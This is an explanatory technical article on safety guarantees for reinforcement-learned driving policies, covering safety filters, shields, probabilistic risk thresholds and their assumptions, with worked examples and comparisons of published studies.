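# Formal safety guarantees for learned driving policies with shields and language guidance

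## Learned driving policies, language guidance and what a safety guarantee says

A learned driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a vehicle observes to a driving action, such as a steering angle, an acceleration or a lane change. Many such policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in simulated traffic, receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and gradually adjusts the network to increase that reward. Researchers have also begun to use language models to write reward functions, suggest manoeuvres or translate traffic law into logic. Neither technique by itself rules out a crash. Many designs therefore add a safety filter, a runtime component that checks each action the policy proposes and passes, changes or replaces it before it reaches the vehicle.

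Papers on these systems use "safe" and "safety guarantee" to mean different things. Some contain a theorem that covers every motion other cars could make within stated limits, while others report a low crash count in a simulator. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know something about how the policies learn, where the safety filter is placed, and what a proof about a car has to assume.

### How a driving policy learns

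Reinforcement learning usually models driving as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, doubted that this holds on a road, since the next state also depends on what other drivers do.

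In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run one on a real car. Ten times a second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, 200 pieces of road geometry, its own speed and its next two waypoints. It then picks one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s² and one of thirteen steering angles. The same network drives all the moving cars in the simulation, a set-up known as self-play.

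Reaching a waypoint earns a reward of 0.25. Hitting another vehicle brings a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is speed in m/s and C is at most 1. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is therefore at most 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, the most that a car gets in one episode. Other terms cover red lights, comfort and lane position. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) says designers usually build rewards this way, combining speed, lane tracking and collision avoidance by hand and relying on expert intuition.

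### Why a collision penalty does not exclude collisions

The penalty does have an effect. Sisask and colleagues gave simulated drivers different values of C, and pairs in which both drivers had a value below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. With C set to its maximum for the final tests, their better policy was still involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across three benchmarks in the CARLA driving simulator. Some were hardly its fault (other cars rear-ended it three times), but two happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop, and three because it used the oncoming lane to pass another vehicle.

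Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained why raising the penalty for accidents is a poor remedy. Training maximises expected reward, and an accident with probability p and penalty r lowers it by only pr. Suppose a cautious policy completes 90% of its overtaking manoeuvres and never crashes, while a bold one completes 99% and crashes once in 10,000 attempts. With a reward of 1 for each completed manoeuvre and a penalty of 100 for each crash, the cautious policy scores 0.90 and the bold one 0.98, and the cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 900.

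To reduce the accident probability to p, the designer has to make the accident penalty r much larger than 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, the penalty must be far above a billion, while ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1. The variance of the total reward then grows roughly as pr², which is larger than r, and this noise makes it hard for the learning algorithm to estimate how to improve the policy. At that accident rate, the algorithm also needs a billion drives, on average, to encounter one accident.

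A penalty can also fail to prevent the behaviour it is meant to deter. The Tartu simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a correctly written reward does not determine how the policy behaves in states unlike those it met in training.

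More careful training methods reduce violations but still do not guarantee safety. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) computes separate gradients for efficiency and safety, reconciles them at every update, and reports "near-zero" constraint violations in simulation. Krasowski and colleagues call all such methods soft constraints. They distinguish these from probabilistic guarantees, which may occasionally let an unsafe action through, and from hard guarantees, which hold throughout training and operation. They reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees. Their search for papers on safe reinforcement learning returned 620 results, of which 47 met that standard.

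### Where language enters, and what lies upstream of the filter

Language guidance means any use of natural language or a language model to shape the policy. It can influence the reward, the training data, the proposed actions or the constraints. For safety, the important difference is whether the language model's output must pass the filter before it can affect the ego vehicle, the vehicle being controlled.

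Reward design happens before the car drives. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a method called Revolve, in which a language model writes candidate reward functions as Python code. The method scores them on a small set of human-annotated driving trajectories and keeps the best through an evolutionary search. The code can be invalid or overfit the few annotated trajectories. Either fault may produce a worse policy, but the policy's actions still go through any filter between it and the vehicle.

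Other systems use the language model while driving. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes the traffic scene to a language model in text and asks for a ranked list of manoeuvres, each a pair such as "stop" and "stay in lane". A verifier goes down the list and releases the first pair that passes. If none passes, or the model does not answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, a verified fallback manoeuvre that ends in a state that can stay safe indefinitely. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the language model the body of the policy network. It retrains some of the model's layers by reinforcement learning to choose between changing left, keeping the lane and changing right, and a separate planner turns the choice into control inputs. Both designs apply the safety check after the language model, so if the check is sound, a hallucinated manoeuvre can make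 the drive slower or less comfortable but not unsafe. The planner in LA-RL contains a slack variable, which lets the optimiser violate a constraint for a penalty so that a solution always exists, so its safety guarantee depends on which constraints the slack relaxes.

Supplying constraints needs more care, because the language model helps write the test that actions must pass. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a framework that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to translate rules from the German road traffic regulations and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until some event, and the metric kind adds time limits. The resulting formulas can become part of the specification, the precise statement of what counts as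 safe. If a translation contains the wrong time limit, the filter will enforce that limit, and no later check will catch the error unless someone compares the formula with the law.

The same review describes a design in which a language model receives the policy's action and retrieved traffic rules, then returns a refined action. The model sits where a safety filter would, but it has no safety proof, so its position alone gives the system no formal guarantee.

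### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter with a safety proof uses what Krasowski and colleagues call a safety function, φ(s, a), which returns 1 if the verifier can show that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a harmless action, but it must never accept a dangerous one. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. Looking only one step ahead would miss cases where a car has not yet collided but is already going too fast to stop.

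Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a queue and can brake at up to 8 m/s². The verifier accepts only braking of 3 m/s² or more, but the policy favours 1 m/s².

With masking, the policy can choose only from the accepted actions. For a finite list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each rejected action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The filter must therefore test the whole list before the policy chooses.

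With replacement, the policy proposes 1 m/s² and the filter substitutes a verified action. The substitute could be a random draw from the accepted range or a fixed fail-safe response, such as full braking at 8 m/s². A fail-safe response takes little computation because the filter needs only one safe action.

Projection substitutes the verified action closest to the proposal, here 3 m/s². This changes the current decision as little as possible, but it leaves the car at the edge of what the verifier accepts. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often left few safe actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors could make the optimisation fail. On a simulated quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward. None of the filtered learners violated the safety specification in these tests, while the unfiltered ones did even after training had converged.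 A hovering quadrotor has no traffic around it, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for cars.

The safety proof for such a filter works by induction. The system starts in a state with a verified action, and each verified action leads to another such state. The proof does not depend on the policy. Wang and Althoff demonstrated this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* by putting random actions through their filter in 2,816 scenarios built from recordings of German highways. The ego vehicle caused no collision and never left the road, but it reached its goal in only 24% of the scenarios and ran out of time in 47%. In nearly 18%, the filter had no safe solution from the start. The remaining 11.5% ended in collisions that Wang and Althoff attribute to other vehicles.

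The guarantee therefore applies only to the policy and the filter together. If the filter is removed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may even be worse than one trained without a filter. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent does not necessarily need to learn what the filter already enforces.

Guaranteeing that the policy itself is safe requires verifying the network. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, considers this infeasible for many driving tasks because it would require determining every traffic situation that could occur, verifying the policy for all of them, and repeating the work after each update. Checking actions online requires considering only the current situation.

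### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee about a driving system can take the following form:

> From every initial state in X0, under model M and assumptions A, property P holds for horizon H.

X0 is the set of starting situations the guarantee covers. M describes how the ego vehicle moves. A contains the proof's assumptions about other road users, the road and the sensors. P is the property proved, for example "no collision" or the weaker "no collision that the ego vehicle causes". H is how long the guarantee holds, which may be one control step, a few seconds or forever. A reader also needs to know whether the guarantee covers the policy itself or only the filtered system.

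Stating a guarantee in this form can narrow it considerably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected penalties as a route to safety and proposed learning only the driving goals, leaving the trajectory to a conventional planner with hard constraints, which they say guarantee safety. In their example, the planner computes ten points at intervals of 0.1 s and keeps them away from the predicted trajectory of each other vehicle. H is therefore one second, and A is the assumption that every other driver follows the single most likely prediction. That prediction can be wrong, in which case the constraints keep the car away from the other vehicle's predicted position rather than its actual one.

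Wang and Althoff collected 29 works on safe reinforcement learning for automated vehicles in a table, with the guarantee they see in each. Fourteen get a "no" of some kind. Four have a guarantee for infinite time, four for the planning horizon and two for one time step. Three guarantees hold with a certain probability, and the last two depend on an accurate model or on linearised dynamics. Some entries show how much can vary:

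| Learner's task and safety method | Guarantee, as Wang and Althoff classify it | Treatment of other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, masking | Infinite time | Prediction from physical limits and traffic rules |
| Highway, projection | One time step | Worst-case assumption |
| Highway, constrained learning | Planning horizon | Static obstacles only |
| Adaptive cruise control, masking | Holds when the model is accurate | No explicit prediction |
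| Intersection, masking | Holds with a certain probability | Most likely behaviour |
| Intersection, replacement | None, since it assumes that braking is always safe | Rules of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model |
| Highway, reward shaping | None, since a reward can only improve safety | No explicit prediction |

All four infinite-time guarantees are for systems that choose from a finite list of manoeuvres. They rely either on predictions built from physical limits and traffic rules or on set-based prediction, which encloses every motion another road user could make under stated limits. Wang and Althoff made this classification themselves, and it leaves open the category that their own method fills, continuous actions with an infinite horizon.

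Their guarantee also has conditions. X0 contains only collision-free states from which the filter's optimiser finds a solution. M is a simplified vehicle model, which they note should be checked against recordings of the real car. A includes the condition that other road users obey traffic law, which is why P is "legal safety", the property that the ego vehicle does not cause an accident. The collisions in 11.5% of random-action runs are compatible with that property, though a passenger may expect a stronger one.

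### The safe distance, worked through

The distance to the car ahead shows how much a single assumption can weigh. Let the ego vehicle travel at speed v, react after time t and then brake at b, while the lead car starts at v_lead and brakes at b_lead. The ego vehicle needs v·t + v²/(2b) to stop, and the lead car needs v_lead²/(2b_lead). The gap must cover the difference:

d = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t

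Wang and Althoff use this formula to decide whether the end of a planned trajectory is safe, and set the distance to zero if the result is negative.

For example, suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.4 s. The ego vehicle needs 75 m to brake and travels 12 m during the reaction time, while the lead car needs 45 m to brake, so the required gap is d = 75 − 45 + 12 = 42 m. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the lead car brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars stand still. The guarantee is that the ego vehicle does not hit the lead car before both have stopped, provided that the gap is at least 42 m at these speeds, deceleration is constant after the reaction time, the ego vehicle achieves at least 6 m/s², and the lead car achieves at most 10 m/s².

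Suppose the road is wet and the ego vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², while the lead car, perhaps on better tyres, still brakes at 10 m/s². The first term rises to 112.5 m and the required gap to 79.5 m. The proof for 42 m is still valid mathematics, but it no longer applies because its assumption about braking is false on this road. Starting from a gap of 42 m, the ego vehicle would hit the stationary lead car at about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

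The values used in published experiments should also be checked. Wang and Althoff list a maximal acceleration of 11.5 m/s² and a reaction delay of 0.3 s. If both cars can brake at that limit, the first two terms cancel at equal speeds, and the formula gives a safe distance of only 9 m at 30 m/s on a straight road. Braking that hard requires very good grip, since the deceleration is greater than the acceleration of gravity.

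### Kinds of evidence

A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has simulated. It can also show, for example, that the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 20 steps stays below a threshold, as long as the probabilities in the model are right. Checking whether the real car and road satisfy the assumptions requires measurement.

A statistical bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, inferred from a sample at a stated level of confidence. It holds for the conditions that produced the sample, which may not include new weather or a new city.

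Simulation results without such a bound are only counts of what happened in the runs. Shu and colleagues report a 100% success rate for LA-RL in light simulated highway traffic, but the system could still have failures too rare to appear in their runs. Counts can still be informative when they are large or reveal faults. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, according to Sisask and colleagues, who then built a similar system and found the red-light trick.

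Measuring safety on real roads requires no model of other drivers, but it does require a baseline for comparison. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in harder surroundings such as San Francisco. The two figures differ by a factor of 32, and only the first is explicitly limited to police-reported crashes. A driverless fleet with one crash per 100,000 km would have eight times the human crash rate by the first figure and a quarter of it by the second.

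## Proofs on finite models of traffic: shields

Engineers build a shield from a specification and a model of traffic with a finite number of states, both written before the car drives. A program searches the model to find which actions are safe in each state. Because the search covers every state, its result holds for every sequence of events in the model, however long the drive. The guarantee does not cover events outside the model, and the models in driving studies so far leave out a good deal of traffic.

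### How a program computes a shield

The specification must be a safety property, which means that any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. "The car never collides" is a safety property because a single collision violates it. A car can satisfy it by never leaving its parking space. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a car that has not arrived after any given number of steps might still arrive later.

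For safety rules that involve timing, the program translates the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress through the rule, and combines the automaton's states with those of the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

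The program then treats the model as a game between the ego vehicle and the environment, which stands for everyone and everything else on the road. The ego vehicle chooses an action, and the environment chooses any response the model permits. The ego vehicle loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The game has no probabilities, so a very rare response counts as much as a common one.

A simple finite model divides the road into cells and places a stopped car ahead of the ego vehicle. A state consists of the number of free cells between the two cars and the ego vehicle's speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step, the policy can lower the speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and the ego vehicle then moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if that speed would take it farther than the free cells allow.

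The program works backwards from the crashes. In the first round it marks as dangerous every state in which all actions lead to a crash:

- gap 0 at speed 2, since even braking to speed 1 needs a free cell;
- gaps 0 and 1 at speed 3, since braking to speed 2 needs two free cells.

In the second round, the computation marks every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to an already marked state. This adds the state with gap 2 and speed 3, where braking leaves gap 0 at speed 2. A third round adds no states, so the computation has reached a fixpoint. The unmarked states form the winning region, in which the ego vehicle can always avoid a crash.

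Now suppose the ego vehicle is at gap 4 and speed 2. Accelerating would leave gap 1 at speed 3, from which even full braking crashes. Keeping its speed leaves gap 2 at speed 2, and the car can still stop by braking to speed 1 and then to 0. Braking at once leaves gap 3 at speed 1. The shield therefore blocks only acceleration. The full list for speed 2 is:

| Gap | Actions the shield allows at speed 2 |
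|---|---|
| 0 | None, since the state is dangerous |
| 1 or 2 | Brake |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Brake, keep speed |
| 6 or more | Brake, keep speed, accelerate |

The environment has no choices in this example. Suppose instead that another car may pull into the gap once and stop there, taking up two cells. The program must now mark a state as dangerous if, for every action, at least one response by the other car leads to a crash or a marked state. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed at gap 4 and speed 2, the gap shrinks to 2, and the other car can then pull in and reduce it to 0 while the ego vehicle is still at speed 2. Braking is therefore now the only safe action at gap 4 and speed 2. The model must also record whether the other car has pulled in yet, which doubles the number of states.

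The running time of this backward search is proportional to the size of the game, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes, but the game can be large.

### What the proof establishes

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that shields built this way are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the filtered system never violates the specification and the shield always leaves at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and all observations so far, that action would create a real chance of a violation that no later choice could remove.

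Both proofs hold indefinitely, during and after training, and for any policy. Both require the model to include everything the real environment can do, though it may be coarse and may include more. If the environment ever does something that the model excludes, the guarantee ends. The game counts this as a win for the ego vehicle because the program has no basis for planning beyond that point.

Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to train a policy when the shield replaces its action. The first penalises the proposed action, but unsafe proposals may still remain in the final policy. The second gives the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned. Unsafe proposals may then even become part of the best policy, since they do no harm while the shield is there. With both methods, the shield has to stay on after training.

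Their paper also contains an early example of a shielded driving policy. A car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The specification was to avoid the walls. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the program computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

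This crude input is enough because the car turns tightly. A quarter turn takes 12 steps and brings the car only about 23 pixels closer to the wall, so a warning at 60 pixels comes early enough. The model contains no other road users, no changes of speed and no sensor error.

### Shields when observations arrive late

Real sensors and computers take time, so a shield acts on an outdated picture of traffic. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds this delay into the game. With a delay of δ steps, the shield receives the state from δ steps ago and the δ actions the car has committed to since. It allows a new action only if the car can stay safe whichever state it might now be in. A pedestrian who can move 1 m per step, and whose position arrives three steps late, could be up to 3 m from the reported position.

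The time needed to solve this game directly grows exponentially with the delay. The method therefore starts with no delay, discards the states from which the ego vehicle cannot win, and repeats the calculation for delays of one step, two steps and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so each round starts from a smaller game.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA and describe this as the first use of shields in a realistic driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approach an uncontrolled intersection. The model records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m, up to 100 m, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s. That makes 1,071 states per car and about 1.15 million for the pair. Every half second, each car can accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or coast. In the other scenario, a pedestrian near a crosswalk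 can move 1 m in any direction every half second.

The program computes each shield once, before the drive. The table gives the computation times. The time for two cars without delay comes from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work.

| Delay | Time to compute, two cars | Time to compute, car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
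| 1.0 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

The driver was a more reckless version of CARLA's built-in one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds and saw no collisions. With longer delays, the shields intervened earlier and for longer.

The guarantee rules out unsafe states for unlimited time, against any behaviour of the other road user that the model allows, but its value depends on how each specification defines "unsafe". The pedestrian specification counts a state as unsafe only if the car is moving faster than 2 m/s, so a car that touches someone at walking pace does not violate it. The two-car specification counts a state as unsafe when both cars are equally far from the crossing. This includes two cars that are each 60 m away, and it omits two cars whose distances differ by 2 m, although real cars in those positions would overlap at the crossing.

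The limit of 2 m/s² is cautious for the ego vehicle, since real brakes are stronger, but not for the other car, whose driver could brake hard and stop in the middle of the intersection. The model does not include that move. It also leaves out steering, any third road user and every sensor fault except delay.

The grid also forces the model to round, because a car at 1 m/s covers only half a metre in one step, a quarter of a cell. The designers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to keep the model conservative, but the pedestrian game still occasionally reached states with no allowed action. No violation followed in the simulator, but the proof no longer applied in those states and so could not rule one out.

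### Adding probabilities

If a shield must guard against every possible response from the environment, some situations leave the car with no safe action, because a pedestrian on the pavement could step out or a sensor could fail at any moment. Probabilistic shields model the environment as a Markov decision process instead of an opponent and allow a small risk.

The program first calculates the minimal probability of harm within h steps, x(s, h), assuming that the car acts as safely as possible from then on. For an unsafe state this is 1. For any other state it is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

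x(s, h) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield allows action a if Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1) is at most a threshold ε. The horizon has to be finite in most cases, because an event with the same small chance at every step will happen sooner or later.

Tolerating a little risk can help the learner. In a test in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. The horizon was 20 steps. With ε at 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with ε at zero. Setting ε to zero forced it to take a long detour.

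The threshold limits the risk of each decision, assuming the car is careful afterwards, but not the risk of the whole drive. Suppose the threshold is 20%, and a drive offers two chances to overtake, each with a 10% risk of a crash, before ending at a junction with an unavoidable 10% risk. These probabilities come from an abstract example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). At the first chance, the minimal risk after overtaking is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield allows it. If the car survives, the risk at the second chance is also 0.19, and the shield allows it to overtake again. A policy that overtakes both times crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the threshold.

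*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this weakness and accepts it. The paper describes an alternative that counts risks the car has already taken, even if nothing went wrong, but this tends to make the filter conservative and hard to compute.

### Two driving studies with probabilistic shields

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues trained a policy to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian present. The specification was to avoid any collision until the turn was complete, with a probability threshold of 0.9999 and no time limit. The policy could choose only actions for which the best possible continuation met that threshold. If no action qualified, the car took the safest one available.

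The model used cells of 2 m, speed steps of 2 m/s for cars and 1 m/s for pedestrians, and four accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². It had 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. Combining all three gives about 23 million states, so Bouton and colleagues solved the problem separately for the car and for the pedestrian, and allowed only actions that passed both tests. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of steps to finish the turn, from 10,000 simulated runs.

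| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of allowed actions | 0.00%, 77 steps | 0.00%, 76 steps | 0.00%, 87 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| Reinforcement learning with the filter | 0.00%, 17 steps | 0.00%, 22 steps | 0.00%, 28 steps |

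With the filter on, even random choice of actions caused no collisions, so safety did not depend on training, as in Wang and Althoff's highway test. Penalizing collisions instead worked less well. When Bouton and colleagues raised the penalty to 5, against a reward of 1 for finishing, the unfiltered learner stayed still and never crossed.

They say that the final policy satisfies the specification with the chosen probability. But the filter applies the threshold to one action at a time, so the overtaking problem arises here too. Each decision can raise the risk by as much as 0.01 percentage points. A turn in the single-car test took 22 decisions on average, so the rule alone limits the collision risk to about 0.2% per turn, roughly twenty times the stated 0.01%. The simulations support a lower figure. They had no collisions in 10,000 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.03%. That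 is still three times the target, and it holds only for the simulator's traffic.

In that traffic, the other car followed fixed rules with some random variation in its acceleration, and it always yielded to a crossing pedestrian. The ego vehicle also received the other car's route in advance, including whether it would turn. Bouton and colleagues left cases where the other car's intentions are hidden to future work. They also note that interpolating between grid cells introduces an error, which a stricter threshold could offset.

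Cano Córdoba applied probabilistic shielding to automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park. A reinforcement-learning controller followed a planned path, and the shield could override the controller's throttle and brake commands but not its steering. He obtained the car's transition probabilities by sampling a detailed simulation of a real vehicle 100 times for each combination of 11 speeds and 7 pedal positions. The pedestrian in the model moves at random, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s along each axis for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children.

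The shield allows an action if its best chance of avoiding a collision within a fixed number of steps is at least a fraction λ of the best chance any action offers. At least one action is therefore always allowed, but the permitted risk grows when the situation is already bad. If the safest action has only a 50% chance of avoiding a collision, the others need only λ times 50%.

The test compared the shield with automatic emergency braking in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each simulated for 20 seconds. Adding the shield cut the share of time the emergency brake was active from 19% to 8%. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 0.65 m/s³ with the shield alone and 1.00 m/s³ with the emergency brake alone. The average distance to the pedestrian was about the same, at 4.07 m with the shield and 4.20 m with the brake. Results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation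 of jerk was 0.65 m/s³ with the shield and 0.80 m/s³ with the brake). They do not include collision counts, so they are evidence about comfort more than about safety.

The pedestrian model has no inertia, so a person's direction at one step doesn't affect their direction at the next. Cano Córdoba considers this tolerable because pedestrians are slow. But random steps largely cancel out over several seconds, so the model can underestimate how far someone walking straight across the car park will get.

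### Limiting the risk of a whole drive

When a specification requires absolute safety, a shield can be both correct and minimally interfering. Heck and colleagues proved that this is not always possible when the specification tolerates some risk. For every risk limit between 0 and 1, they constructed a five-state model in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policy.

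Suppose that the car is equally likely to go down either of two roads, that each road offers a reckless action that always causes a crash, and that the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one road meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both always crashes. When the car is on the left road and the policy proposes the reckless action, the shield cannot determine whether the policy would also have been reckless on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless action on the right to keep a policy that is reckless on both roads within the limit, and then it interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only on the right.

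A shield therefore has to assume something about the roads the car did not take. Heck and colleagues defined an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour on those roads, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the worst. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

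Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between the two. They keep to the limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example, such a shield could reserve the whole risk for the left road. Heck and colleagues build towards one gradually, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. After each drive, they add actions that the policy proposed, provided that the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The update has to wait until the drive is over because, as they proved, updating the shield at every step can let unsafe policies through.

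One test model was a power-management system that had to serve requests before its battery ran out. With a 1% limit on risk, a common type of shield that applies a threshold at each step blocked nothing and left the risk at 47.9%. The new shield held it to 1.0% while allowing 79% of the proposed actions. The other models were grid worlds with slippery cells or delivery drones, the largest with about 87,000 states. None involved driving, and the proofs require exact knowledge of every transition probability.

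Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed that last requirement. They estimate a confidence interval for each transition probability from samples and require the shield to keep the risk within the limit for every combination of probabilities in those intervals. They proved that any policy that complies with the shield meets the limit in the real system if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. In their experiments, this condition held with 95% confidence.

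To limit total risk, the shield tracks a risk budget throughout the drive. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The expected value of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, must not exceed the current budget, and each state must receive at least its unavoidable risk. In the overtaking example, with known probabilities, the car starts with a budget of 0.2. The first overtake has a 10% chance of a crash, which uses up 0.1. If the car survives, it has at most 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 left. A second overtake would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the car skips the first overtake, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and may make the second.

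Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions, a shielded policy can earn almost as much reward as the best safe policy. This seems to conflict with the impossibility result, but their policy gives the shield more information by dividing its risk budget between the two roads in advance.

This method needs a lot of data. With few samples, the intervals are wide and the shield is restrictive. In one version of the game Pac-Man, the program could not construct a shield at all until it had more samples. Shields that used the estimated probabilities without intervals earned good rewards from fewer samples but often broke the safety limit. The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each state and action, all from simulators of games and a media-streaming system.

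Rare events make the method difficult to apply to traffic. If an event never occurs in 20,000 samples, the method's 95% interval still allows a probability as high as about 1 in 5,400, and a model with many transitions needs wider intervals. Sampling also cannot show that an event is impossible, so the method needs either a list of the transitions that can occur or a minimum probability for each one that does, neither of which is easy to justify for driver behaviour.

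### State explosion, caution and dependence on the model

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of road users. On the CARLA grid, each additional car multiplies it by 1,071, so three cars need about 1.2 billion states and four need more than a trillion. Current methods can handle billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but real applications may need far more. Halving the cell width for both position and speed makes a two-car model sixteen times larger.

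One way to keep the model small is to leave out whatever has no bearing on safety, such as the destination. This works well, but other cars must stay in the model. Another is to compute the shield during the drive and look only a limited number of steps ahead, but then the guarantee no longer covers an unlimited horizon. The driving studies instead used a separate shield for each road user and restricted the car to actions that every shield allows. This keeps each model small, but the separate proofs no longer combine into one for the whole scene. For example, the shield for a pedestrian ahead may allow only braking while the shield for a cyclist close behind allows only acceleration, which leaves the car no permitted action even though each shield is correct.

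Cano Córdoba encountered no such conflict in his experiments, since hard braking is usually safe at low speed. Bouton and colleagues also used hard braking as their fallback and state that it is always safe in their scenario. That assumption is reasonable in a car park but much stronger in fast traffic, and Wang and Althoff's table lists one intersection method as having no guarantee because it relies on it.

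The second objection is that shields are too cautious. Cano Córdoba and colleagues found that a robot collecting treasure in a grid world while avoiding a child scored 42.5 without delay and 26.8 with a delay of three steps. In CARLA, their shields switched on and off repeatedly because they acted on worst-case assumptions that did not come true. According to the thesis, this can erode users' trust.

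Minimal interference is a partial answer because the caution then comes from the model. Engineers can reduce it by narrowing what the model lets other road users do, but the proof then rests on a stronger assumption. The slowdown can also be modest. In the intersection study, the filtered policy needed 28 steps and the unfiltered one 22 when both a car and a pedestrian were present. With a pedestrian alone, the filtered policy was faster.

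The hardest objection to answer is that shields depend on a model. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that this is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, a filter needs some description of that environment to judge the action. They add that the description can be rough as long as it is cautious. This is a good reason to have a model, but it does not show that any particular model of traffic is cautious enough. Confidence intervals help with uncertain probabilities, but not when the model lacks a state altogether (for example, because it has no cyclists), when a camera classifies a pedestrian as a post, or when road users are hidden from the sensors.

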